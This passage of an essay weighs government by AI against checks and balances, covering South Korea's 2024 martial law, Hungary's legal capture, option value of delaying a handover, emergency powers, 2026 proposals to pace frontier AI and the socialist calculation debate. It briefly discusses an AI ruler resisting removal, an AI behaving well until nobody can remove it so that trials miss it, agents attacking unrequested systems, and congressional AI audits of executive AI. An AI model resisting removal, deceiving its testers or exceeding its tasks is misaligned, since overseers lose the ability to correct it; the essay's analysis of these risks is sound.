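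At 12:24 a.m. soldiers smashed a window and entered the main building. Staff piled furniture in the hallways to slow them down. At 1:02 all 190 members present voted to end martial law, and the troops began to leave within the next hour, according to The Korea Times (2024). Yoon agreed to lift martial law at 4:27, about six hours after his broadcast, and it formally ended after a cabinet meeting at about 4:30.

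The Assembly then impeached Yoon on 14 December 2024 by 204 votes to 85 (Michigan Public, *South Korea's parliament votes to impeach President Yoon Suk Yeol*, 2024), and the Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year prison sentence against him, while he was also appealing a life sentence for rebellion.

Madison's mechanism fits these events well. The legislators had the means to stop the president, because he had to obey their vote, and a strong motive, because they expected soldiers to arrest them. The leader of Yoon's party broke with him, so party ties did not disable the check. But the vote came only 38 minutes after soldiers entered the building, and legislators could hold it only because the army hadn't enforced its own orders and the troops hadn't forced their way past the crowd and furniture blocking them. If Yoon had commanded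 machines that could seal the doors at 10:23 and cut off the livestream, the same constitution might not have stopped him.

### Capture by legal steps

Hungary shows how a government can remove checks on its power without using military force. In April 2010, Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its small ally won about 53 per cent of the vote, which gave them 68 per cent of the seats. Hungary has a single legislative chamber, and two-thirds of its members could rewrite the constitution, so the two parties could do so without opposition votes.

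The new majority changed the nomination rules so that it could choose Constitutional Court judges without the opposition's agreement. When the court struck down a retroactive 98 per cent tax on severance pay that autumn, parliament barred the court from reviewing most budget and tax laws and passed the tax again. It then enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15. A new constitution took effect in January 2012. Parliament lowered the retirement age for ordinary judges from 70 to 62, which forced out roughly one in ten. The European Union's top court ruled against this in November 2012, but by then new appointees had filled many of the senior posts. In 2013 parliament amended the constitution to include several measures that the Constitutional Court had rejected.

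Parliament had also passed a new electoral law, and in 2014 Fidesz kept two-thirds of the seats with about 45 per cent of the vote. Nearly every step followed the legal procedure. Hungary still had a parliament, a president, courts and a media regulator, but most of them would have counted as one veto player under Tsebelis's absorption rule. This was because a single election had given Fidesz a two-thirds majority, which was enough to change all the other rules.

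This capture fell short of catastrophic power concentration because opposition parties could still compete. They won the Budapest mayor's office in 2019. Tisza, which had only recently become a serious force, took about 30 per cent of the vote in the June 2024 European election. Orbán also depended on voters and on money from the European Union.

Such decline is common. V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, asks more than 4,200 scholars and country experts to score hundreds of features of government. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 44 countries, with 41 per cent of the world's population, that were becoming more autocratic in 2025, compared with 12 countries in 2005. *New study shows global democracy hasn't been this bad since 1978* (UTS, 2026) reports that 19 per cent of people live where elections are free and fair but the checks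 on government are badly compromised, and only 7 per cent live in countries with both fair elections and working checks.

The United States, Madison's own example, is among the countries that have declined. V-Dem's measure of the legislature's power to constrain the president fell by a third in 2025, to its lowest level in over 100 years, while the measures of elections held steady. One party controlled the presidency and both chambers of Congress that year. Madison expected legislators to defend Congress because their own power depended on it, but many may have had more to gain from loyalty to their party's president.

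These scores rest on experts' judgements, and the size of the decline depends on how researchers average them. The average has fallen by 10 per cent since its peak in 2012 if every country counts equally, and by 30 per cent since 2003 if countries are weighted by population. Nord and colleagues find that 70 per cent of autocracies that start to democratise succeed, though only 18 countries were democratising in 2025. Nothing in this record suggests that checks, once established, last without upkeep. It also includes no case of a society recovering from rule by an AI, which wouldn't age or need officials.

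### Checks that protect injustice or block action

Some checks exist to protect privilege. Montesquieu wanted a hereditary chamber of nobles with a veto over laws, partly because the public would otherwise attack the nobles' privileges, which he admitted were "obnoxious to popular envy". In the United States, southern senators used the right of unlimited debate to stop civil rights bills for decades, which prolonged segregation. They also used it to hold up the Civil Rights Act of 1964 for 60 working days.

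Tsebelis points out that stable policy is good for people who like the existing policy and bad for people who don't. A benevolent AI ruler would have the advantage of being able to end an injustice like segregation quickly, but a ruler with that power could impose an unjust law just as quickly, and the victims would have no senator to obstruct it. Better design can reduce the harm that checks do when they keep unjust laws in place. For example, a constitution can require broad agreement to take rights away and only a simple majority to extend them, though people will sometimes disagree about which of these a law does.

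Vetoes can also block things that most people want. Montesquieu thought the Roman tribunes did "infinite mischief" because they could stop the executive as well as legislation. The European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, had a milder version of this problem because an informal agreement let any member government hold up decisions in the Council of Ministers, its main legislative body. After the members agreed in the mid-1980s to let large majorities decide more questions, the Council took up hundreds of new laws and completed the single market within five years, by Tsebelis's account. The change removed individual vetoes on those questions without giving one government command over the rest, so deadlock alone is not an argument for a single ruler.

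Deadlock can still endanger the checks themselves. Tsebelis expects that if a political system cannot produce change, judges or officials may start making policy, or the regime may collapse. Yoon complained, even as he backed down, that the Assembly was paralysing the state with repeated impeachments and budget manipulation. That didn't justify sending in soldiers, but after years of deadlock a public might be more willing to excuse another attempt to rule by force, or to welcome an AI that promised to end the quarrelling.

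### Rulers without human ambition

Madison wrote that if angels governed, "neither external nor internal controuls on government would be necessary". Supporters of government by AI could accept this and say that alignment is a way of making angels. An AI has no children to enrich and need not crave praise, so perhaps the record of human tyrants doesn't apply to it.

Some of the evidence about unchecked rulers probably doesn't apply to AI. For example, rulers who become cruel because they fear a coup are weak evidence of how a system without fear would behave. Jones and Olken's results are more relevant, because they measure what unconstrained leaders did to the economy, whatever their motives. Machel may well have believed that nationalising the land would help Mozambicans. An unchecked ruler's sincere mistake can last until the ruler dies, and an AI may never die. Windows on Theory argues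 that the United States has lasted 250 years because of its checks and balances, not because its presidents were all saints or geniuses.

An AI without ambition would still pose risks. Training could give it a goal slightly different from the one people intended, or its owner could alter the system. It could resist removal because staying in charge helps with almost any goal, even a harmless one such as keeping the reservoirs full. If copies of one system decided every court case in the country, an error that would otherwise have affected a single courtroom would affect all of them. Independent bodies with the power to stop the AI would help against each of these dangers if they could recognise the problem.

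Officials without ambition would also be weaker checks on one another. A human judge resists a president partly because judges have less power and status on a court that always gives in. An AI judge trained to be helpful and indifferent to its status might do what the president asked. Developers could train it to defend the court's authority, but the court's independence would then depend on that training, and if the same company also supplied the president's AI, the two might fail together. People who stand to lose a seat, a budget or their own freedom when another office oversteps already have a motive to resist. Madison's mechanism would need such people in at least some of the offices, with enough technical help to see what the AI was doing and a way to stop it that the AI did not control.

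## What slow decisions protect and what they cost

Checks slow a government down, and some exist for that purpose. Sweden's parliament must pass a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election between the two votes. The British House of Lords can delay most bills for about a year but can't veto them. In Switzerland, opponents of a new federal law can force a referendum by collecting 50,000 signatures within 100 days.

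Other delays do nothing useful, because nothing could happen during them that would change the decision or its result. British governments tried several times in the 1970s to make drivers wear seat belts, but the bills ran out of time or fell when an election came, and the requirement didn't take effect until 1983. The Australian state of Victoria had required seat belts since 1970, so Parliament could have learned whatever it needed to know from there.

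The Swiss delay gives opponents time to organise, and the Swedish one lets voters replace the parliament that proposed the amendment. Delay can also let tempers cool. In 427 BC the Athenian assembly voted to kill all the men of Mytilene, a city that had rebelled, and sent a ship with the order. The next day many citizens regretted it, and a second vote narrowly reversed the first. According to the historian Thucydides, a second ship arrived just in time to stop the massacre.

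Delay can also let people undo one step before the next one builds on it. Under Sweden's rule, Hungary's governing majority would have had to wait until after the 2014 election to amend the constitution, instead of weakening the Constitutional Court in several quick steps. Fidesz won that election too, so the delay might only have postponed the outcome. Delay protects people when an action has to wait for review, but it helps whoever is acting when the review comes afterwards. Many of the judges the Hungarian government had forced to retire had been replaced before the European Union's top court ruled in their favour.

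### Learning before an irreversible choice

The standard account of why waiting for information is valuable comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs can be a reason to restrict it. For example, an owner who clears a forest for farmland this year can't get it back. If the owner waits, they might learn next year whether the forest contains a valuable medicine, and can still clear it then. Cost-benefit analysis usually compares clearing the forest now with keeping it forever, which leaves out the option of waiting.

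Option value is the gain from being able to choose after learning. In the version that Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives, it is the difference between two averages:

option value = E[max(clear, keep)] − max(E[clear], E[keep])

E is the expected value, the average over all possible outcomes weighted by their probability. The first term is the average result if the owner can make the better choice in each possible future. The second is the result of the single choice that is better on average. The first can never be smaller, because an owner who learns the truth can always ignore it. This holds even if the owner doesn't mind risk.

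Suppose a permanent handover to an AI would gain 100 if the AI were good and lose 1,000 if it were bad, and there is a 90 per cent chance that it is good. The expected value of handing over now is (0.9 × 100) − (0.1 × 1,000) = −10, so people should refuse. But suppose they would lose only 5 by waiting to run a test that passes every good system and catches four out of five bad ones. If they handed over power only to an AI that passed, the chance of handing it to a bad one would fall to 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, and the expected value of waiting would be 90 − 20 − 5 = 65.

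Waiting has turned a bad bet into a good one, so a supporter of handover has as much reason to want the test as an opponent. Even someone who thinks the AI has only a 5 per cent chance of being bad would value an immediate handover at 45 and a tested one at 80. In this example, waiting is better unless that chance is below about 0.6 per cent.

The table shows what happens under other assumptions. In the rows with a rival, handing over power now would prevent the rival's AI from ruling everyone.

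| Change to the example | Hand over now | Wait and test | Refuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | −10 | 65 | 0 |
| Waiting costs 80 | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| The test tells people nothing | −10 | −5 | 0 |
| People can undo a bad handover, so it loses only 50 | 85 | 84 | 0 |
| A rival has a 50% chance of going first with an equally risky AI | −10 | 25 | −5 |
| A rival has a 50% chance of going first with an AI that is bad half the time | −10 | −195 | −225 |

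Fisher stresses that postponing a decision has value only if the decision maker learns something by waiting and can still choose afterwards. An AI that behaves well until nobody can remove it would pass any trial, so people would put up with the delay and learn nothing.

There is little reason to delay a handover that people can undo if it goes badly, because trying the AI out is itself a test. A country could therefore fairly quickly give an AI it can remove control of hospital scheduling, and still insist on years of delay before any permanent handover.

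On these numbers, hurrying makes sense against a much more dangerous rival but not against an equally dangerous one. But nearly everyone in a race thinks the others are the dangerous ones, so all of them could use the bottom row to justify hurrying at once.

The size of the loss matters more than any of this. If the loss from a bad AI were 100,000 instead of 1,000, a test that missed one bad system in five would not be good enough. It would have to catch more than 99 per cent of them before a handover was worth the risk. Two people could accept the whole argument and still reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about the size of the loss. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes a similar result from a study of forests in Costa Rica, where the value of waiting justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than the value of the forests themselves.

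### What waiting costs

The argument is weakest where it assumes that waiting keeps every option open. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs in one direction. A patient who dies while a committee deliberates has lost every option. The OECD chapter similarly notes that waiting for better climate science avoids unrecoverable spending but allows irreversible warming. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* notes that reversibility is a matter of degree, and that delay can reduce the benefits of an action or miss the chance to act.

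In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that was cured a few years later, and predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year, most of them from disease, so if the prediction is even partly right, a year's delay in developing AI could mean millions more deaths. This is a strong argument for quick medical research but a much weaker one for quickly handing government to AI, since an AI can discover a drug without governing anybody. Delaying the handover would leave people under worse government in the meantime, and the harm from that could still be large.

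The political scientist Francis Fukuyama uses the word "vetocracy" for a political system that delays nearly everything. In *Political Order and Political Decay* (2014), he argues that America's many checks, combined with polarised parties and well-funded interest groups, let minorities block measures that most people want. He contrasts the United States with Britain, where a government with a parliamentary majority can usually pass its budget. British voters can also remove that government, so Fukuyama's argument supports giving fewer groups a veto, but it doesn't support a ruler whom nobody can dismiss.

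Some threats also grow while a legislature debates. If infections double every three days, they multiply by 128 during a three-week debate. The legislature may then need far harsher measures than it would have needed at the start.

### Emergency powers

Most constitutions deal with this problem by letting the executive act first and answer for it later. Article 48 of Germany's Weimar constitution of 1919 let the president take the measures needed to restore public safety, including using the army and suspending seven basic rights, such as free speech. The president had to immediately inform the parliament, the Reichstag, which could revoke the measures.

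The Reichstag's power was weaker than it looked, because the president could dissolve it. When the Reichstag revoked decrees containing Chancellor Heinrich Brüning's budget in July 1930, President Paul von Hindenburg dissolved it the same day and soon issued the budget by decree again. At the election that September, the Nazis went from 12 seats to 107, which gave other parties a good reason to tolerate decrees and avoid another election. The Reichstag passed 98 laws in 1930 but only 5 in 1932, while the number of emergency decrees rose from 5 to at least 60. By the time Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, Germans were used to government without parliament. After the Reichstag fire, Hindenburg signed a decree that suspended civil liberties with no end date, and it stayed in force until 1945.

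A sunset clause makes a power lapse on a fixed date unless somebody renews it. The government therefore has to act to keep an emergency going, whereas under Article 48 the Reichstag had to act to end one.

A sunset clause helps only if the person who benefits from the power doesn't control its renewal. The Enabling Act of March 1933, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without the Reichstag, was due to lapse after four years, but by then the Nazis had banned every other party, and the Reichstag renewed it. In the United States, presidents renew their own emergencies, and one concerning Iran has been in force since November 1979. South Africa has a stronger rule. A state of emergency there lapses after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for at most three months at a time, and every extension after the first needs the votes of 60 per cent of the members.

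*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that a citizens' assembly, a group of ordinary people drawn by lot, could decide before an emergency what officials may do when there is no time for debate. An assembly could also review afterwards whether officials had acted legitimately. Both tasks would be harder if an AI ran the emergency response, because it might also supply most of the evidence about whether the emergency was over.

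### Human checks on fast machines

South Korea's National Assembly voted against martial law two hours and 39 minutes after the president announced it. That is very fast for a legislature, but software can do a lot in that time. The blog post *Rapid fire governance* warns that if AI runs the executive branch, a month's delay by Congress might allow years' worth of damage to democracy. Organisations could also change faster than regulators can follow. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar compares getting much better AI to a company becoming 10 or 100 times as large. A year-long competition inquiry would end with findings about a company that had since changed beyond recognition.

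People couldn't keep up by reading every decision. An official who spent two minutes on each could check 240 in an eight-hour day, so checking an AI that made a million decisions a day would take more than 4,000 officials. One official who read a random sample of 240 would have about a 91 per cent chance of seeing a fault that affected one decision in a hundred, but would almost certainly miss a single order that transferred control of the army.

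One solution is to give the slower branches AI of their own. *Rapid fire governance* proposes giving Congress AI as strong as the executive's, with as much computing power, and access to everything the executive's AI agents read and write. If Congress found unconstitutional behaviour, it could quickly stop paying for the executive's computing. This would address the difference in speed, but Congress would depend on its own AI to detect abuses. Both branches' systems could share a flaw that hides an abuse, so the plan also has several independently built AIs audit one another. Congress would learn less from reading the agents' reasoning if frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing it down, as the UK AI Security Institute reported.

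The other solution is to make the AI wait. If an order to move troops has no effect until a committee signs it, the committee can spend a week on a decision that the AI reached in a second. This suits large, visible steps such as a new law or a constitutional change. It would not stop an AI from gaining influence through thousands of small steps, such as persuading officials to rely on it. The signature is also a weak safeguard if the committee can't judge what it is signing. And a country that makes its AI wait acts somewhat more slowly than countries that don't.

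### Proposals to slow AI development

That last difficulty dominated the 2026 debate about slowing down AI itself. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier (2026)*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI research. The signatories, who included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

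In September, Amodei made a case for pacing that closely fits the logic of option value. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers couldn't have learned much about alignment from the models of the time. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so there is far more to learn, and he believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He was also alarmed when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

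His next essay suggested a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic promised to try 14 days. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project estimates that the longer period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the 14-day period by about two weeks. The two-month figure is very uncertain and rests on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Lifland welcomes waiting periods but thinks making the risk very small would take many years.

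Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a complete stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Häggström (2026) disagrees. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he compares the industry to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks Anthropic has offered to slow down to about 85 when it ought to stop. Whether he is right depends on how close the danger is, which nobody knows. But if the next few generations of models could be dangerous, two weeks is very little time to learn anything.

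People also disagree about who should set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race. The White House mostly left the matter to the companies. In late September, the leaders of six large technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

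The political scientist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang would give the decision to ordinary people. Their essay, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), proposes a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. They think the race resembles a stag hunt, a game theory problem in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, but any of them can catch a hare alone. Every hunter prefers the stag, but one who doubts the others will go after a hare. Similarly, every company might prefer a shared slowdown and still race because it doesn't trust its rivals.

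Suppose a company gets 10 if everyone slows down, 4 if it races, and nothing if it slows down while another company races. It should slow down only if it sees more than a 40 per cent chance that all its rivals will do the same. If each rival is 80 per cent likely to keep its word, independently of the others, the chance that all of them will slow down is 51 per cent with three rivals but only 33 per cent with five. If inspections raised each rival's reliability to 95 per cent, the chance with five rivals would rise to 77 per cent. This is why Landemore and Tang stress verification and a witness that all sides believe. They argue that evaluators who are hired by the companies and apply the companies' own definitions of risk could not reassure a rival government.

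The analogy fails if somebody prefers winning to a shared slowdown. President Trump rejected calls to slow down in September, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". A government that believes this will race even if it is certain its rivals would stop, so a witness cannot change its decision. In October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he had also turned down cooperation with China on the subject, although Amodei credits the White House with steps towards a hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other. American voters are more cautious than their president. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compares five differently worded polls in which between 55 and 77 per cent said that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop.

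A global assembly might also be too slow to set the pace of anything. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* concedes that the best version, in-person deliberation in as many countries as possible, would take a few years that the world may not have. AI could speed up some of the work. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), AI tools helped process contributions from more than 100,000 people for a British government consultation in 2023. But the main reason to hold an assembly is to let people argue and change their minds, which takes much longer than sorting their opinions.

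Even without an agreement, a country that is ahead can wait for as long as its lead lasts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of an advantage over China to take reasonable precautions, and has other ways of holding China back. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the lead. The United States could probably wait 60 days and stay ahead, but its lead is shorter than the many years that Lifland thinks safety requires, so waiting that long would probably need China's agreement.

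## Whether one system can hold the knowledge governing requires

An AI that governed a country would need to know what its people have, what they can do and what they want. A plumber knows which valves stick in an old hospital, and a farmer knows which corner of a field floods. Facts like these are dispersed knowledge, meaning knowledge of local conditions, skills and wants that is spread among many people and recorded nowhere in full. In the socialist calculation debate, economists have argued since 1920 about whether a central authority could make good use of this knowledge. They had human planners in mind.

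### Prices, planners and tin

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises opened the debate with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920). He accepted that people in a socialist state could still trade consumer goods. If they regularly swapped one cigar for five cigarettes, officials would learn what cigars were worth. But the state would own every mine, turbine and machine tool, so nobody would buy or sell them and they would have no prices. Suppose officials had to choose between damming a river for electricity and extending a coal mine. An engineer could list the concrete, steel and labour each project needed, but without prices nobody could work out which would cost the country more.

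Oskar Lange, a Polish socialist, replied in 1936 that planners could set the prices themselves. A planning board would announce a price for steel and tell factory managers to produce as cheaply as they could at that price, expanding output until the last unit cost as much to make as it sold for. The board would raise the price if factories wanted more steel than the mills produced, and lower it if steel piled up. Lange assumed that this trial and error would eventually reach prices at which supply matched demand. By 1967 he thought even this method old-fashioned, because a computer could solve the equations for these prices "in less than a second". He still saw a use for markets where the equations were too many or too complex for any computer.

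Friedrich Hayek, a younger colleague of Mises, doubted that anyone could even write the equations down. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) gives the example of a shipper who earns a living by filling cargo ships that would otherwise sail half empty. The shipper's knowledge is out of date after a few days. Hayek thought that such knowledge "cannot enter into statistics", because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in place and quality. He concluded that decisions that depend on it should stay with the person on the spot.

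That person also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek's answer was that prices provide it. In his example, tin becomes scarce because a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for it, and the people who use tin don't need to know which. Suppose tin costs £20 a kilo before the shortage, and replacing each kilo with another material would cost a toymaker £24 and an electronics firm £60. Buyers compete for the remaining tin and its price rises to £25, so the toymaker switches to plastic and the electronics firm keeps buying tin. A well-informed planner would have ordered the same thing, but would have needed both firms' figures, while each firm needed only its own figure and the price.

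But a price doesn't show what caused a shortage. The toymaker would like to know the cause before rebuilding a factory, because it affects whether the shortage will last a week or ten years. Prices also respond only to people who can pay.

### Too much to calculate

More computing power helps most with the arithmetic part of the problem. Planners have to allow for the goods that industries use up in supplying one another. Suppose that making a tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal, and mining a tonne of coal wears out a tenth of a tonne of steel. To deliver 95 tonnes of steel to the public, the country must make 100 tonnes of steel and mine 50 tonnes of coal, because the mines use up the other 5 tonnes of steel. This calculation is easy with two products, but the Soviet economy had about 10 million.

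In *Calculation, Complexity And Planning*, Cottrell and Cockshott (1993) worked out how long a mid-1980s supercomputer would need to do this calculation for 10 million products.

| Method | Time needed |
| --- | --- |
| Solve all the equations exactly | About 1.5 million years |
| Approximate the answer in 20 rounds | About 3 years |
| Approximate it, storing only the inputs each product really uses | About 17 minutes |

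The last step saves so much time because most products have few direct inputs. Bread needs flour and an oven, but no ball bearings. Cottrell and Cockshott assume about 100 inputs per product, so the computer can ignore nearly all of the 10 million possible ones.

The 17-minute calculation produces a consistent plan, in which the mines get enough steel and the steelworks enough coal. It doesn't find the best plan, because somebody has to decide beforehand what the public should receive. *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, by the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012), considers the harder problem of finding the best plan. With the standard methods, a problem with a thousand times as many variables takes about 30 billion times as long. Shalizi generously supposes that a computer could handle 12 million products in one second. But planners have to treat the same product in different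 places as different variables, because a coat in Smolensk is no use to somebody in Moscow. With a thousand locations, the calculation would take about a thousand years.

Computers and algorithms have improved since 2012, so the thousand-year estimate is out of date, but the difficulty still grows steeply with the size of the problem. Planning is even harder where production has large fixed costs, as with an airline route or a steel mill, because no general method is known for solving such problems quickly. But to beat a market, planners only have to get closer to the best plan than the market does, and markets also work badly when fixed costs are large.

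Shalizi considers splitting the economy among many processors that mostly ignore one another, a crude workaround. Each processor would look rather like a firm. This spreads out the calculation but not necessarily the power, since a single AI could own all the processors and overrule any of them.

### Facts that nobody has written down

A fast computer is no help if the data are missing. Cottrell and Cockshott addressed this problem in another work, where they proposed linking cheap personal computers in every enterprise. Businesses have since done much of this for their own reasons. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, suggest that a local shopkeeper once knew better than any distant executive which customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream, and that Walmart's sales data can now reverse this advantage. Hayek's objection to statistics is also considerably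 weaker than it was in 1945, because an AI can keep a separate record for every ship and voyage that a statistician then had to lump together.

The argument still holds for facts that leave no record. Sales records don't show that a customer stopped buying fish because her husband died, and no amount of computing will recover that reason if nobody recorded it. Sensors might record such facts, but somebody has to install them and people have to accept them.

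Some knowledge is hard to record because its owner can't put it into words. An experienced nurse may see that a patient is getting worse without being able to say how they can tell. Machine learning can work from enough examples without an explanation, so this no longer looks like the firm barrier to central planning that it once did. If a hospital keeps records of thousands of patients and what happened to them, a model may learn to detect the same signs. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point to systems that learn from experts' transcripts and eye movements. They say people keep an advantage in rare cases, where there are few examples to learn from, but they expect this advantage to shrink.

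The AI company Thinking Machines cited Hayek in July 2026 when it described productive knowledge as "tacit, local, fleeting" and held by the people who acquired it through their work. DBx (2026), a blogger who quotes the company approvingly, adds that AI can no more replace markets than an abacus can. The comparison is unfair to AI, since an abacus can't learn a nurse's judgement from records. The company's point about work is harder to answer, since people learn local conditions largely because they have decisions to make. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's example, a café manager who owns the ovens gains more from learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat than one who works for a head office. If an AI made all the decisions, it might inherit today's local knowledge, but people might stop acquiring more.

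### Reasons to lie

A factory manager who expects next year's target to depend on this year's output has a reason to understate what the factory can do. Hayek raised this problem against Lange in 1940. He asked what would stop managers from cheating and thought that checking their calculations would take an army of inspectors. Shalizi also expects people to lie to planners about their resources, and knows of no good mathematical remedy.

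Economists have since worked out fairly exactly how far a remedy can go. Mechanism design is the study of rules that lead people to a good outcome even when each pursues their own interests. Leonid Hurwicz, who founded the field, showed in 1972 that even when just two people exchange goods, no rule can guarantee all at once that the exchange achieves all possible gains, that neither person ends up worse off, and that each always does best by being honest.

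Voting has a similar limit. Suppose nine councillors must choose between a reservoir, a pipeline and a desalination plant, and the option with the most votes wins. Four like the reservoir best. Three prefer the pipeline, then desalination, then the reservoir. The last two prefer desalination, then the pipeline, then the reservoir. If everyone votes honestly, the reservoir wins with four votes. But if the last two pretend to like the pipeline best, the pipeline wins five to four, and they get their second choice instead of their third.

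A different voting rule could fix this case but would fail in others. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved this in the 1970s. Their theorem covers rules that pick a single winner without chance, where at least three options can win and voters may rank them in any order. Every such rule either makes one voter a dictator or sometimes lets a voter gain by lying. Nobody gains by lying under a dictatorship because only the dictator's answer counts, so the dictator learns nothing by asking the others.

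There are ways round the theorem in special cases. If residents are choosing a daily water limit and each wants it as near as possible to their own ideal, the council can take the middle answer. With ideals of 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 litres, the limit is 70, and the resident who wants 80 gains nothing by claiming to want 200. Payments can help too. *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) compares elections with auctions because in both, a central body collects information scattered among many people and applies a fixed rule to it. In one kind of auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. A farmer who values a water right at £500 should bid £500. Bidding less wouldn't reduce what she pays if she wins and might lose her the water, while bidding more might make her pay more than the water is worth to her. But a poor farmer's honest bid may be low because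 she is poor, and few people would want an auction to decide whether their country goes to war.

More computing power doesn't weaken the theorem, which holds however clever the ruler is. Better monitoring helps against lies about facts, because a satellite can check a reported harvest. It helps less against lies about wants. An AI could stop asking people what they want and infer it from what they do, but once people know this, they have a reason to change what they do. A farmer who learns that green fields get more water next year may plant a crop just to be seen growing it. Only an AI that could read minds would escape the problem entirely, and most people would not want that.

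This is a problem for the idea that a wise ruler could ask everybody what they want and add up the answers. It does not favour parliaments, since their members also vote tactically.

### Wants that form as people choose

A ruler can't learn everything people will want by asking them, because some of those wants don't exist yet. Lange observed in 1967 that the television industry created the demand for television sets. Even a thorough survey in 1900 could not have found that demand. People also guess wrong about things they already know. Shalizi expects that they would be unhappy even with a perfectly executed plan that everyone had agreed to, because they would have been guessing at what they wanted and what it would be like to get it. They need a way to express this afterwards, and the market gives them one because producers quickly find out what doesn't sell.

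Cottrell and Cockshott accept that an economy needs experiments, but deny that only capitalists can run them. They propose an innovation budget for people with new ideas, divided between at least two agencies so that an inventor turned down by one can try the other. This is a sensible precaution, and it means that even these defenders of central planning don't want a single judge of what is worth trying. An AI ruler could also fund rival experiments, but it would still decide which of them had succeeded.

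Shalizi's other objection is that a country has no agreed goal. A computer can't look for the best plan until somebody decides how many towels are worth giving up for one more nappy. A firm can use profit to decide, but a nation can't, because its planners set the prices from which they would calculate the profit. Citizens could vote on a summary of the plan, but officials would then have to fill in millions of details, and each detail would favour some people over others. Markets don't solve this fairly either, because they give more weight to whoever has more money. Shalizi notes that at the extreme this means letting poor people starve.

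### The new case for planning

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give the most careful recent argument that AI favours central control. They compare a chain of stores whose head office owns everything with one whose local managers own their stores. Let λ be the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, and let α be the share of that value, before coordination, that she could produce without head office. There are N stores, and head office can handle K of them at once. If local knowledge can travel to head office, central ownership is better whenever

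λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 stores, an α of 0.2 and a head office that can handle only 10 stores, coordination has to make effort about 12 times as valuable before central ownership is sure to be better. If AI lets head office handle all 100, a factor of about 1.2 is enough. But if a store's manager can't pass on her knowledge, she should own the store, however much head office can process.

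Some businesses have already moved in this direction. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system to tell its shops when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, a co-founder, said the manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". The four largest American retailers' share of sales has risen from less than 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent today. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that these trends may not predict what more powerful AI will do. When Anthropic let a model run a small online shop, the shop failed to make a profit.

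Mises's answer to examples of this kind was that a nationalised factory could keep sensible accounts as long as private firms surrounded it, because it could use their prices. Walmart too buys its lorries and sells its ice cream at prices it doesn't set alone, and it can go bankrupt. Walmart shows that a very large organisation can plan, but not that an economy could do without prices. In *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, Zou likewise accepts that AI strengthens the case for some kinds of planning, such as organising deliveries, but concludes that Hayek's argument still holds.

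Simulations can test a planner without a surrounding market. In *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, Fernández Salguero (2026) built artificial economies with 150 industries and ran each one under a planner and under a market. In the final test, the planner averaged 0.11 and the market 0.31 on a combined score for problems such as unmet needs, inequality and pollution, where lower is better. Fernández Salguero then explains why this proves little. The planner knew which industries supplied which, while the market's firms did not use this information. In one typical economy, about 41 per cent of industries had no firm at all. The program also fixed the planner's rights violations at zero. The study is most useful as a warning that a designer's choices can easily determine the result in advance.

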